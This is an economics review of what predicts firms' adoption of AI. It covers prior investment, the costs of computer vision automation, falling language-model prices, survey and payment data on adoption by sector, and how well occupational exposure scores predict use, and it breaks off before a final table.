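In the Korean study, already having cloud computing did not help predict which firms would adopt AI. This seems to conflict with the US results, probably because the Korean study compares firms within the same industry, while Gan compares whole sectors. Cloud use may identify the kinds of industries that suit AI without showing which firms in them will move first. Many firms seem to have bought AI and the technologies it relies on together, so cloud adoption would have given a forecaster no advance warning. However, these estimates cover a single year and depend on a few hundred adopters at most.

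In Germany, R&D is among the strongest predictors of AI use. *Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) used innovation surveys from 2019 to 2025 and measured firms' characteristics in the period before their AI use. Firms that did R&D continuously were 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar firms that did not innovate. Larger firms and those with more graduates were also more likely to use it. The paper's tables include no measure of capital intensity.

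About 70% of German firms that used AI in 2023 relied mainly on AI from other developers, up from 60% in 2019. Firms that did R&D continuously were 5.6 percentage points more likely to use AI developed mainly by others, so building their own AI doesn't fully explain the link between R&D and AI use. Firms that do research may also be better at judging new tools, or they may have more work that the tools can help with.

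The German survey also offers some support for vintage effects. In 2025, a firm twice as old as an otherwise similar one was about 2 percentage points less likely to use generative AI, as one would expect if old systems and habits get in the way. The Korean study found that age had no clear effect after accounting for other differences between firms.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, provides the best evidence here for capital spending in general as a predictor of AI adoption. It uses surveys of about 12,000 EU firms a year from 2019 to 2024. Typical users of AI or big data analytics invested about 65% more per employee than non-users and had more than three times the total assets, although their fixed assets grew at the same rate. These comparisons don't adjust for industry or firm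 size. The investment figure also combines machinery and buildings with software, research and training, so we can't tell which kind of spending goes with AI use.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI raised output per worker by 4%, and that the gain was larger at firms that also invested in software and data or in training. If managers expect the larger gain, firms that already make such investments have more reason to adopt AI.

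Tangible capital therefore helps predict the adoption of robots and other machines that fit into an existing production line, provided that the line has tasks they can do. There is little evidence that it predicts the adoption of AI software. To forecast software adoption, analysts should use earlier digital investment to rank broad sectors, and R&D, skills and organizational capital to judge which firms within them will move first. A capital intensity figure that combines buildings, machines and software is unlikely to predict either kind of automation well.

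## The price of AI systems and the scale of use

A firm's earlier investment affects how much more it must spend before it can use AI. The most detailed estimates of that spending come from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Researchers at MIT and IBM have twice calculated which vision tasks would be cheaper to automate than to leave to workers, and both results depend heavily on how many workers share one system.

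### A separate system for each firm

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues identified 420 tasks in O\*NET that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for damage. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be to count as fit for the job, and collected about nine answers per task. The required accuracy determined how many example images a firm would need to adapt an existing vision model to the task, and so how much it would spend on data and computing.

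Svanberg and colleagues added engineering costs, which they assumed were $1,765,000 to build each system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. They also assumed that each system lasts five years. In their model, a firm automates a task if the system's total cost is less than its workers would cost over the same period, with future amounts discounted by 5% a year.

In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that spotted spoiled food would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. Five years of those savings are worth roughly $65,000 today, while engineering alone costs about $2.9 million. A company would need around 220 bakers for the savings to cover just the engineering.

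Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would be cost-effective for 23% of the wages that US businesses spend on vision tasks. Vision tasks account for only 1.6% of all wages, so this share is about 0.4% of all wages. A firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

The result is not very sensitive to any single cost. Varying the assumptions one at a time, including an 80% cut in engineering costs, never raised the share above 33%. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, it reached 49%. The wages at stake vary so much that some tasks would not justify a $1,000 system, while others would justify one costing more than $100 million. Svanberg and colleagues say costs must therefore fall exponentially for automation to grow linearly, since each tenfold fall makes only another portion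 of the work worth automating.

Cheaper computing helps even less if other costs stay the same. If computing makes up $200,000 of a $1 million system, a tenfold fall in its price lowers the total by only 18%. Two members of the team make this point in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* and expect data and staff to become the bottleneck as computing gets cheaper.

Svanberg and colleagues also back-tested their measures against the risk of unemployment in broad occupational groups from 2010 to 2020. Together, the share of vision work and how close that work was to being worth automating explained 10.9% of the variation, compared with 0.1% for Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Another index, which left out the cost of AI, explained 10.7%, so the test gives little reason to think that adding costs improved the prediction.

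### Choosing how accurate the system should be

The 2024 study assumes that a system either matches a worker or isn't worth building. Its successor, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, lets the firm choose how accurate to make the system and keep workers for whatever it can't do. The firm minimizes

total cost = wages for the task × (1 − visual share × share of visual work saved) + cost of the AI system

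Greater accuracy saves more labor but makes an AI system more expensive. A firm therefore improves its system until a little more accuracy would cost more than the labor it saves. If the system reaches the accuracy of a typical worker before then, the firm automates the visual work completely. Otherwise it automates part of the work, or none if even a basic system costs too much.

To find out how cost rises with accuracy, Li and colleagues trained an image model in 80 different settings, varying the amount of data, the length of training, the size of the model and the number of categories it had to tell apart. Their results fit the formula

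remaining error = constant × (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G)

where D is the number of images, T the number of training steps and M the size of the model, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. For a task with two categories, b is about 0.4. Halving the part of the error that comes from too little training therefore takes nearly six times as many steps, and halving it again takes six times as many as that. This is why the last few points of accuracy can cost more than all the others.

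The next step is to convert accuracy into hours. Li and colleagues treat a visual judgment as a process of ruling out possibilities, and assume that a worker's time is proportional to the uncertainty that remains:

share of visual work saved = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the AI leaves) ÷ (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the job tolerates)

Suppose a worker sorts parts into 16 equally common types. This takes four yes-or-no questions, because each answer halves the possibilities. An AI system that narrows the choice to two types leaves one question. If the job tolerates no mistakes, the system has done three-quarters of the work. If the job tolerates errors equivalent to half a question, only 3.5 questions are needed, and the system has done 3/3.5, or 86%, of the work.

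The assumption draws on psychology experiments in which people take longer to respond when a choice involves more uncertainty. It is less convincing for a radiologist, who may have to study the whole scan even when the AI has cut the list of possible diagnoses to two. If so, the model overstates the savings from partial automation, because it leaves out the time needed to look at the case again.

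In the model, a fairly small system saves 80% of the work on a task with two categories. A medium-sized one, which needs 100 times as much computing for each round of training, saves 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase in size raises the saving from 35% to 75%. A firm with a simple task may therefore do best to buy the small system and leave the remaining work to its staff. A small system does little for a firm with a complicated task.

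Li and colleagues applied the model to the same 420 tasks, which belong to 263 occupations. They asked 3,778 people familiar with the work about typical error rates. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgments and categories each task involves and how much of it is visual, and five researchers checked those estimates. Inspecting a delivery truck, for example, involves about 20 judgments with two possible answers each.

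The share of an occupation's work that it pays to automate depends heavily on how many categories the system must distinguish. When one system serves a whole industry group, it pays to automate 24% of the working time of airport security screeners, whose tasks mostly involve 15 categories or fewer. That is nearly all of their visual work. For zoologists, who may have to distinguish some 260 kinds of animal, it pays to automate 6% of working time, less than half of the time they spend on vision tasks.

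### Why 23% and 11% are not comparable

Li and colleagues find that if each firm builds its own systems, automation is cost-effective for 10.8% of visual work, measured by wages. Full automation accounts for 2.4 percentage points of this and partial automation for 8.4. The earlier figure was 23%, but the two studies count different things, so the difference doesn't mean that AI has become less worthwhile.

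The 2024 study counts all the wages for a task once a system is cheaper than the workers. The 2026 study counts only the visual part of each task, and only the work that the AI saves. Suppose a firm has two vision tasks and pays $100,000 in wages for each. It automates the first, which is 60% visual, and the AI saves 90% of the visual work. It leaves the second, which is entirely visual, to its staff. For the same decisions, the 2024 method gives $100,000 out of $200,000, or 50%, and the 2026 method gives $54,000 out of $160,000, or 34%.

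The 2026 study also assumes higher costs. It adjusts engineering costs for rising pay, which brings the cost of building a system to $2.14 million, and assumes firms retrain systems six times a year instead of once. A system must match a typical worker to replace one fully, whereas the earlier study required only the lowest acceptable accuracy. Allowing partial automation has the opposite effect, since a firm can now buy a cheaper system.

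Both percentages are rough estimates. Both studies take their engineering costs from a single IBM project that forecast data over time and didn't involve images. These costs also assume that human engineers do the work, so more firms will be able to afford a system if AI coding tools make that work much cheaper.

### One system for many firms

Sharing a system matters far more than any of these assumptions. If one system serves all the firms in an industry group, the 2026 estimate rises from 10.8% to 96.7%, and one system for the whole economy raises it to 99.6%. The pattern is the same in the 2024 study, where the whole-economy figure is 88%. When every firm must build its own systems, more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, because most are far too small.

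Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome, but their figures support this only where firms build their own systems. If one system served the whole economy, full automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for 95.8% of wages for visual work, and partial automation for less than 4%, because the cost of extra accuracy would be spread over so many users.

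A forecaster should ask whether many firms do a task in the same way, because a supplier could then sell one system to all of them. Labor's share of costs doesn't show this. Small dental practices and small specialist workshops could have identical accounts, but dentists all read similar X-rays, while each workshop makes different parts.

The figures for shared systems are best read as upper limits because the models leave out several costs. Svanberg and colleagues point out that O\*NET puts the interpretation of X-rays and ultrasound scans in one task, although a system that finds broken bones may be useless for finding cancer. Firms may refuse to share the images a supplier needs. Finding customers also costs money, and the study cites a sales blog's figure that sellers of business software close as few as 20% of potential deals.

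### From vision systems to language models

Firms that use language models start out much closer to sharing the cost of a system with other firms, because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has already paid for the training and customers pay for what they use. Svanberg and colleagues expected language models to carry over from one task to another better than vision models do, and noted that firms often have plenty of text for adapting them. They still thought many uses would require specialized knowledge, such as details of a firm's products.

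They also doubted that general models would displace specialized ones, partly because they expected progress in general models to slow. That expectation now looks wrong, at least for language models. The 23% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much office work AI could profitably do in 2026, but the reasoning behind it still applies to anything a firm has to set up for itself.

The price of using language models has fallen fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023, across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill.

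In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science exam correctly, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the fall at roughly 725-fold. This is unusually steep, since a price falling 13-fold a year would fall only about 47-fold over 18 months.

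Other estimates vary widely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for a given score. It also finds that running the most advanced models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they are larger and do more reasoning before they answer. A firm's costs will therefore fall sharply if it keeps using AI for a task AI can already do, but may rise if it always uses the best model.

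### What firms pay for AI and for labor

Most firms still spend very little on AI compared with wages. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* describes a study of 21,559 US firms by the corporate card company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. In their first three months of using AI, the heaviest adopters spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month, and light adopters spent $2.78. For an employee who costs $30 an hour, the heaviest adopters' spending equals the cost of about 67 minutes of work a month, and the light adopters' equals less than six minutes. At that level of spending, it seems unlikely that subscription prices keep most firms from using AI more.

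*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's records to compare firms' spending on AI with their spending on freelancers hired through websites such as Upwork and Fiverr. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, freelancers' share of the firms' total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later.

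Firms that spent a larger share of their budgets on freelancers before ChatGPT's release later spent a larger share on AI, and they increased their AI spending earlier. This is some of the most direct evidence that a firm's spending on replaceable labor predicts AI adoption. But it covers only freelance work, which firms can stop buying without laying anyone off, and it compares firms rather than industries.

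Stevens also estimates how much AI spending accompanied each dollar cut from freelance budgets. The answer is 3 cents for the firms that had relied most on freelancers and 30 cents for a group that had relied on them less. Taken at face value, AI costs a small fraction of the labor it replaces. There are several reasons to be cautious:

- The data leave out Google's and Microsoft's AI products, as well as the staff and computing that firms need to run AI themselves.
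- Stevens groups firms by their freelance spending in a single quarter. Some firms in the top group will have been in the middle of an unusually large project, and their spending would have fallen afterwards without any AI.
- The 30-cent estimate is statistically significant only in the last quarter of the data.

Replacing freelancers also accounts for very little of what these firms spent on AI. The freelance share fell by 0.52 percentage points. If 3 to 30 cents of AI replaced each dollar of freelance work, the replacement would have taken 0.02 to 0.16 of the 2.85 points spent on AI. The rest went to other uses, which could include helping employees or doing work that nobody did before.

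### The cost of a completed task

Prices per question understate what a firm pays when AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, do longer pieces of work, because the firm also pays for checking and for failed attempts. The expected cost of a completed task is the cost of one attempt, including computing and checking, divided by the success rate. Demirer and colleagues' model treats the worker's time the same way.

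Suppose a task takes an employee two hours at $30 an hour, or $60. An agent uses $4 of computing per attempt and succeeds half the time, and each attempt takes the employee 20 minutes to check, which costs $10. A completed task then takes two attempts on average and costs $28. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the cost falls to $20.80. If computing stays at $4 but the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the cost falls to $17.50, so the higher success rate saves more than a 90% cut in the price of computing.

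If checking takes an hour and the agent succeeds only 40% of the time, checking alone costs $75 per completed task, which is more than the employee costs. Even these calculations are optimistic because they assume that staff catch every error, and a mistake that reaches a customer can cost far more than another attempt.

Unreliability still seriously limits AI on difficult work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Research is harder to hand over than sorting invoices, so the result doesn't rule out reliable agents in routine office work.

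### What a tenfold price fall changes

If prices fall 13-fold a year, they fall tenfold in about 11 months. At the slower rates in *The Price of Progress*, a tenfold fall takes between 12 and 17 months. The table shows how a tenfold fall would affect four invented firms, each deciding whether to hand one task to AI. The AI costs $15 for each hour of work it takes over before the fall, and $1.50 after it. Checking the AI's work takes 10% of the original hours at every firm except the law firm, where it takes 90%. All amounts in the table are per year.

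| | Insurer: claims | Call center: calls | Law firm: contracts | Small shop: bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 20,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Hourly wage | $30 | $15 | $80 | $25 |
| Wages without AI | $600,000 | $750,000 | $160,000 | $7,500 |
| AI at $15 an hour | $300,000 | $750,000 | $30,000 | $4,500 |
| Checking | $60,000 | $75,000 | $144,000 | $750 |
| Set-up | $60,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
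| Total with AI at $15 | $420,000 | $885,000 | $194,000 | $13,250 |
| Total with AI at $1.50 | $150,000 | $210,000 | $167,000 | $9,200 |

At the higher price, only the insurer saves money. The call center also saves money at the lower price. Its low wages had prevented this before, because AI at $15 an hour cost as much as the people answering the phones, even before checking and set-up. Hourly wages are therefore a weaker predictor of automation when AI is cheaper, since $1.50 an hour is well below almost any US wage. At that price, the call center has the largest saving, $540,000 a year, because it has the largest wage bill for the task.

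The law firm and the shop would not adopt even if AI were free. The price of AI can decide the matter only if

checking time as a share of the original hours + set-up cost ÷ wages for the task < 1

The sum is 0.2 for the insurer and 0.18 for the call center, but 1.025 for the law firm and about 1.17 for the shop. The law firm needs an AI system whose contracts take less time to check. The shop needs a ready-made product that costs less to set up, perhaps as part of the accounting software it already uses.

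Further price cuts would save the insurer and the call center more money but wouldn't change the decision. If they still don't use AI at $1.50, the reason must be something the calculation leaves out, such as regulation, doubts about quality, or managers who haven't looked into it.

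## Which industries adopted generative AI first

Suppliers of AI charge firms in different industries much the same prices, but some industries have adopted it far faster than others. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US business establishments used AI in late 2026, with the share above 60% in computing and publishing. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers broader sectors and puts the national rate at 19.8% in May 2026, with rates of 39.7% in information (software, telecommunications, data hosting and media), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. A forecast based on industry costs should explain this order, provided the order is consistent across data sources.

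### Do surveys and payment records agree?

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, ask employed adults whether they use generative AI for their jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) ranks seven industries by the share of Ramp's corporate card customers in each that pay for AI.

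The table compares the three. Most of the figures come from Allen or are calculated from the changes Allen reports. The health care rate comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of Census data. The survey figures date from late 2025, except retail's Census rate, which is from May 2026. Ramp's ranking is from September 2026.

| Sector | Firms using AI (Census) | Workers using generative AI | Place among seven industries (Ramp) |
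|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% | 1 |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% | – |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 63% | 2 |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% | – |
| Health care and social assistance | 21% | – | 5 |
| Retail | 14% | 32% | 4 |
| Wholesale | 13% | 48% | – |
| Manufacturing | 12% | 40% | 3 |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% | 7 |

The surveys of firms and workers rank sectors in nearly the same order, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight sectors that have both figures. Information, professional services and finance take the top three places in both surveys, and accommodation and food comes last.

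The middle of the ranking is much less certain. Only two percentage points separate retail, wholesale and manufacturing in the Census column, and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, puts the standard error of these sector rates at 1 to 3 points. The worker survey is even noisier for small sectors. Bick and colleagues report that its rate for wholesale went from 35% to 62% between the first and second quarters of 2026, which is too big a jump to be real.

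The Ramp and Census rankings of the six sectors they share have a correlation of 0.77, and differ only in that manufacturing and health care swap places. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of US firms, and its records omit free tools and AI built into other software. A doctor's office whose record-keeping system drafts notes, for example, might count as an AI user in the Census survey but not in Ramp's data.

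*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI. Larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use it, while older firms and those with older directors were less likely to. The pay result fits the adoption condition. The productivity result suggests that early adopters within an industry may have smaller labor shares than their competitors, as with robots.

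### Why the levels differ so much

In late 2025, the Census survey put adoption at 18% of firms, while an employment-weighted survey of executives put it at 78%. Allen attributes the gap mainly to this weighting and to the mix of firms in each survey.

Using a supplement to the Census survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) find in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that weighting raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%. That leaves 46 points of the 60-point gap unexplained, so weighting probably isn't the main reason for it.

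Differences in the questions probably explain much of the rest. The executives chose from a list of seven technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles, whereas the Census Bureau asks about any use of AI in the past two weeks. About a tenth of Census respondents also say they don't know whether their business uses AI.

Some managers who answer surveys seem unaware that their staff use AI. According to Bonney and colleagues, firms that together account for 41% of employment said their workers used AI for work tasks. Around the same time, 41% to 43% of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI at work. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI and almost nobody elsewhere did. The worker survey also covers people outside private business, but that is unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

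Ramp's data, by contrast, probably overstate adoption. More than half of the businesses in its index paid for AI in September 2026, about twice the Census rate, even though the index leaves out free tools. Ramp's customers are probably unusually keen on software, and the index counts a firm as an adopter even if it pays for very little AI.

When the Census Bureau broadened its question to any business function in November 2025, the national rate of AI use rose to 17.3%, from 10% in September. The new wording may also have moved health care up the ranking. In May 2025, 8.3% of health care organizations used AI, compared with 11.6% in finance and 15.1% in education, according to Open Minds' *Ctrl + Staff*. Under the new question, health care has been slightly above the national rate. A clinic that uses AI for letters and billing might well have answered no to the old question and yes to the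 new one.

In October 2026, an executive order led the bureau to change the wording again and ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the first survey with this wording, the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6% in health care and from 24.6% to 24.2% nationally. The fall in health care could be noise, but it is a reason not to read much into small changes in late 2026.

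Firms' expectations have predicted the national rate of AI use fairly well over six months. In January 2026, 22.4% of firms expected to be using AI by July, and 21.7% were, according to WeWork's *The New AI Divide*, which draws on the Census survey. Lichtenberg reports that the latest rate was 2.3 points above firms' forecast from six months earlier. The errors can be larger for smaller groups of firms, and those with 100 to 249 employees fell 8.7 points short of their January forecast. Still, for the next six months, asking firms about their plans probably works better than studying their accounts.

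### What firms use AI for

The Census supplement ran from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those the bureau contacted. The results could be biased if firms interested in AI were more likely to reply.

Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Bonney and colleagues found the least use in distribution, production and sourcing. Most adopters (57%) used it in no more than three of the 15 functions listed. The low use in production is a problem for forecasts based on labor's share of costs, because manufacturers' wages go largely to production workers.

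Workers use generative AI mostly for text. Among firms whose staff used it, 85% said staff used it to write or edit documents, about half to search for information, and 45% to summarize documents. Only 13% mentioned coding. In 65% of cases, workers used AI for three tasks or fewer. Some firms had not adopted AI in any function but had workers who used it, and others had adopted it but had no workers who used it.

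Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, summarizes how AI changed work at the firms that used it:

- 44% said it supplemented or improved work that an employee already did.
- 10% said it performed a task that an employee used to do.
- 11% said it introduced a task that nobody had done before.

Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms used AI only to augment tasks, which seems to conflict with the 44% figure. The two probably differ because the 66% excludes adopters that reported no effect on tasks.

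AI still rarely takes over employees' tasks, but where it does, it is taking over more of them. Among firms where this had happened, the share reporting that AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years, and the share reporting a moderate number rose from 13% to 22%. The other 71% reported a small number. Since 18% of US firms had adopted AI and only 10% of those had used it to replace any tasks, about one US firm in 800 had handed a large number of tasks to AI.

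Tabarrok notes that 64% of adopters made no changes to their business to use AI, while 15% trained staff, 15% developed new workflows and just over 1% hired people with AI skills. Most adopters therefore had almost no set-up cost to recover, so they could adopt AI without expecting to save much labor.

The bureau also asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the latest round, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% reported no change. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. Tabarrok finds much the same result after weighting by employment. More than 90% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on their firms' employment over three years.

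Information, the first sector to adopt AI, was the only one where fewer than 92% of firms reported no change in employment from AI. In WeWork's figures, 4.5% of information firms said AI had increased employment, which implies that more than 3.5% reported a decrease. The sector has therefore seen the most change in both directions.

Bonney and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions or invested more in changing their operations. After accounting for those two factors, they found no clear link between workers' use of AI and job cuts. Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better commercially, though this may be because successful firms have more money to try new tools.

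These answers count firms rather than jobs, so a company that cut 500 people and one that hired two would cancel out in the unweighted figures. Firms also can't report jobs that their own use of AI eliminated at a competitor.

### Testing labor's share

If labor's share of costs determined who adopted first, the sectors that spend the largest share on staff should have the highest rates of AI use. The next table compares labor's share of gross output with the Census adoption rates given earlier for eight sectors. Retail's 29% labor share comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis accounts. The other labor shares are rough estimates, good enough for an approximate ranking but not for ordering sectors with similar shares.

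| Sector | Labor's share of gross output | Place by labor's share | Place by AI use | Squared difference | Mostly office work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | about 50% | 1 | 4 | 9 | No |
| Professional services | about 45% | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Accommodation and food | about 35% | 3 | 8 | 25 | No |
| Retail | 29% | 4 | 5 | 1 | No |
| Finance and insurance | about 27% | 5 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
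| Wholesale | about 25% | 6 | 6 | 0 | No |
| Information | about 20% | 7 | 1 | 36 | Yes |
| Manufacturing | about 17% | 8 | 7 | 1 | No |

The squared differences add up to 76, so the rank correlation is 1 − 456/504, or about 0.10. Labor's share is almost unrelated to the order of adoption here. If errors in the estimates moved sectors up or down one place, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.33.

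The correlation stays weak under other reasonable choices. With the worker survey, which has no figure for health care in the table above, it is −0.29 across the other seven sectors. Counting retailers' and wholesalers' sales in full, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does, would probably put both sectors at the bottom by labor share and raise the original correlation to 0.29. Real estate is left out because its output in the national accounts includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which makes its labor share tiny. Adding it in last place would bring the correlation to about −0.02.

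Eight sectors are too few to support a firm conclusion. A correlation would need to be above about 0.74 or below −0.74 to have less than a 5% chance of arising between unrelated rankings. Even if the true correlation were a moderate 0.5, a sample of eight sectors would show 0.10 or lower roughly one time in six. But a relationship as strong as the one between AI use in 2017 and AI use in 2025–26 would be very unlikely to produce a correlation that low.

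Task exposure predicts adoption better, even when measured crudely. A sector has a "yes" in the last column if most of its staff do office work, which generative AI suits best. The three sectors with a "yes" are also the top three for adoption. If the rankings were random, this would happen one time in 56. Treating the column as a two-level exposure score, with tied sectors sharing their average rank, gives a rank correlation with adoption of about 0.85.

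This comparison favors exposure, because it is easy to draw the line between office work and other work correctly after seeing the results. A forecaster in early 2023 would probably have chosen the same three sectors, but might also have included real estate. A fairer test would cover more than eight sectors and use exposure scores published before firms adopted generative AI.

The table has no column for tangible capital because sector averages would be hard to interpret. The information sector, for example, includes both software publishers, which need few buildings or machines, and telecommunications companies, which own large networks. AI use also varies within the sector. It is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, compared with 39.7% for the whole sector in May, although part of that gap reflects growth since then.

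### Software firms, restaurants and hospitals

The information sector and the accommodation and food sector account for 61 of the 76 points of squared difference. Labor's share of revenue measures how much a company spends on staff, but not what kind of work they do. Information companies spend a relatively small share of their revenue on staff, but much of the work is writing, analysis and coding. Restaurants spend a larger share on staff, most of whom cook, serve or clean.

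The share of restaurant and hotel workers who use generative AI at work rose from about 15% in mid-2024 to 31% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick and colleagues. AI doesn't seem to save them much time. Poleg's *Where Generative AI Saves Time, by Industry* uses the same survey to show that workers in hospitality save around 1% of their hours, compared with 3% to 4% in information, professional services and finance.

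Labor's share of revenue is more useful for estimating what the hours saved are worth. If firms could turn all the time saved into lower payroll, a 3.5% saving would be worth about 1.6% of revenue in professional services but only 0.7% in information, because professional services firms spend more than twice as much of their revenue on staff. In accommodation and food, a 1% saving would be worth about 0.35% of revenue. Information adopted first even though professional services has more to gain by this measure. The time savings are self-reported and depend on how much workers already use AI, so they couldn't have been used to predict adoption.

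In the survey that ended on November 1, 2026, 25.3% of health care businesses used AI, compared with 25.0% of businesses nationally, so health care's reputation as a slow adopter is out of date for the sector as a whole. Nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, according to Kent Applied. Both kinds of business spend heavily on staff, but doctors' offices have more notes, letters and bills to write for each employee, while much of the work in a nursing home is physical care.

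Labor's share could still matter among sectors with similar tasks. Excluding accommodation and food, the four sectors where most work is not office work rank in the same order by labor's share and by AI use, from health care down to manufacturing. Because there are only four sectors, and the differences between the last three are within the margin of error, this pattern is a reason to test labor's share and type of task together but doesn't show that the combination predicts AI use.

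Of the businesses that did not expect to use AI in the next six months, 62% said it did not apply to them, the same main reason firms gave for not adopting technologies in the Census Bureau's 2019 survey. Lack of knowledge about what AI could do was a reason for 22%, and concerns about privacy or security for 21%. Among the smallest firms, 63% said AI did not apply to them, compared with 42% of the largest. Some of them may be wrong, especially where the owner does the paperwork in the evening and doesn't think of it as a cost.

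Executives expect the largest job losses from AI in sectors that are among the slowest to adopt it. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to reduce employment at their own firms by an average of 0.7% over three years, with larger reductions in accommodation, food services, wholesale and retail. Executives may not make these cuts, and employees in the United States expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

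## Exposure alone against exposure plus cost, by occupation

Eight sectors are too few to show how well exposure scores predict AI use, or whether adding costs would improve the prediction. Occupations allow a better test because there are hundreds of them and economists published several exposure scores before ChatGPT existed.

### How well exposure scores predict use

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Because O\*NET lists about 2,000 detailed work activities, the survey showed each worker only the ten most important for their occupation. Workers ticked the ones they did, 4.7 on average, and said which of those they regularly used generative AI for. The answers give an adoption rate for each occupation and for each task. The task rate is the share of people doing a task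 who use AI for it.

Rates of AI use by occupation range from 5% for animal caretakers to 87% for computer research scientists. Rates by task are lower, with a maximum of 61% for reading documents to gather technical information. Even in jobs where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the work.

The table shows how much of the variation in these rates each exposure score explains. Besides the scores by Webb, Felten and Eloundou, it includes a 2018 index of exposure to machine learning by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The three versions of Eloundou's score give no credit, half credit or full credit to tasks that need additional software.

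| Exposure score | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson (2018) | 0.6% | – |
| Webb | 23% | – |
| Felten | 53% | – |
| Eloundou, no credit | 5% | 7% |
| Eloundou, half credit | 40% | 34% |
| Eloundou, full credit | 50% | 44% |

Bick and colleagues give the range for occupations as 5% to 53%, which leaves out the 2018 index.

Felten's index explained the most, and because it dates from 2021, hindsight can't account for its success. This is much better evidence for exposure than the match between office work and adoption across eight sectors. But a forecaster in 2021 had no data on chatbot use to help choose an index, and could have picked the 2018 one, which was almost useless. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) also finds large differences between exposure scores. Scores that use AI's results on benchmark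 tests predict adoption better than those that use patents or focus on language models.

Eloundou's ratings predict AI use far better when tasks that need additional software get full credit than when they get none. A likely reason is that developers have since built much of that software, and chatbots can now search the web and read files. At least in this case, a forecaster would have done better to ask what AI could do with good software than what it could do alone.

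Survey noise explains little of the variation that exposure scores miss. Occupations' adoption rates correlate at about 0.82 between one survey round and another. Averaging four rounds gives a reliability of 4 × 0.82/(1 + 3 × 0.82), or about 0.95, so a perfect predictor could explain about 95% of the variation. This applies to occupations with at least ten respondents in every round, and the limit is lower for rarer occupations. Still, most of the gap between the 53% that exposure explains and the 95% limit must come from real differences that exposure doesn't capture.

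### Where the scores miss

Bick and colleagues predicted each occupation's adoption rate from Eloundou's full-credit score. The table shows some of the largest overestimates and underestimates.

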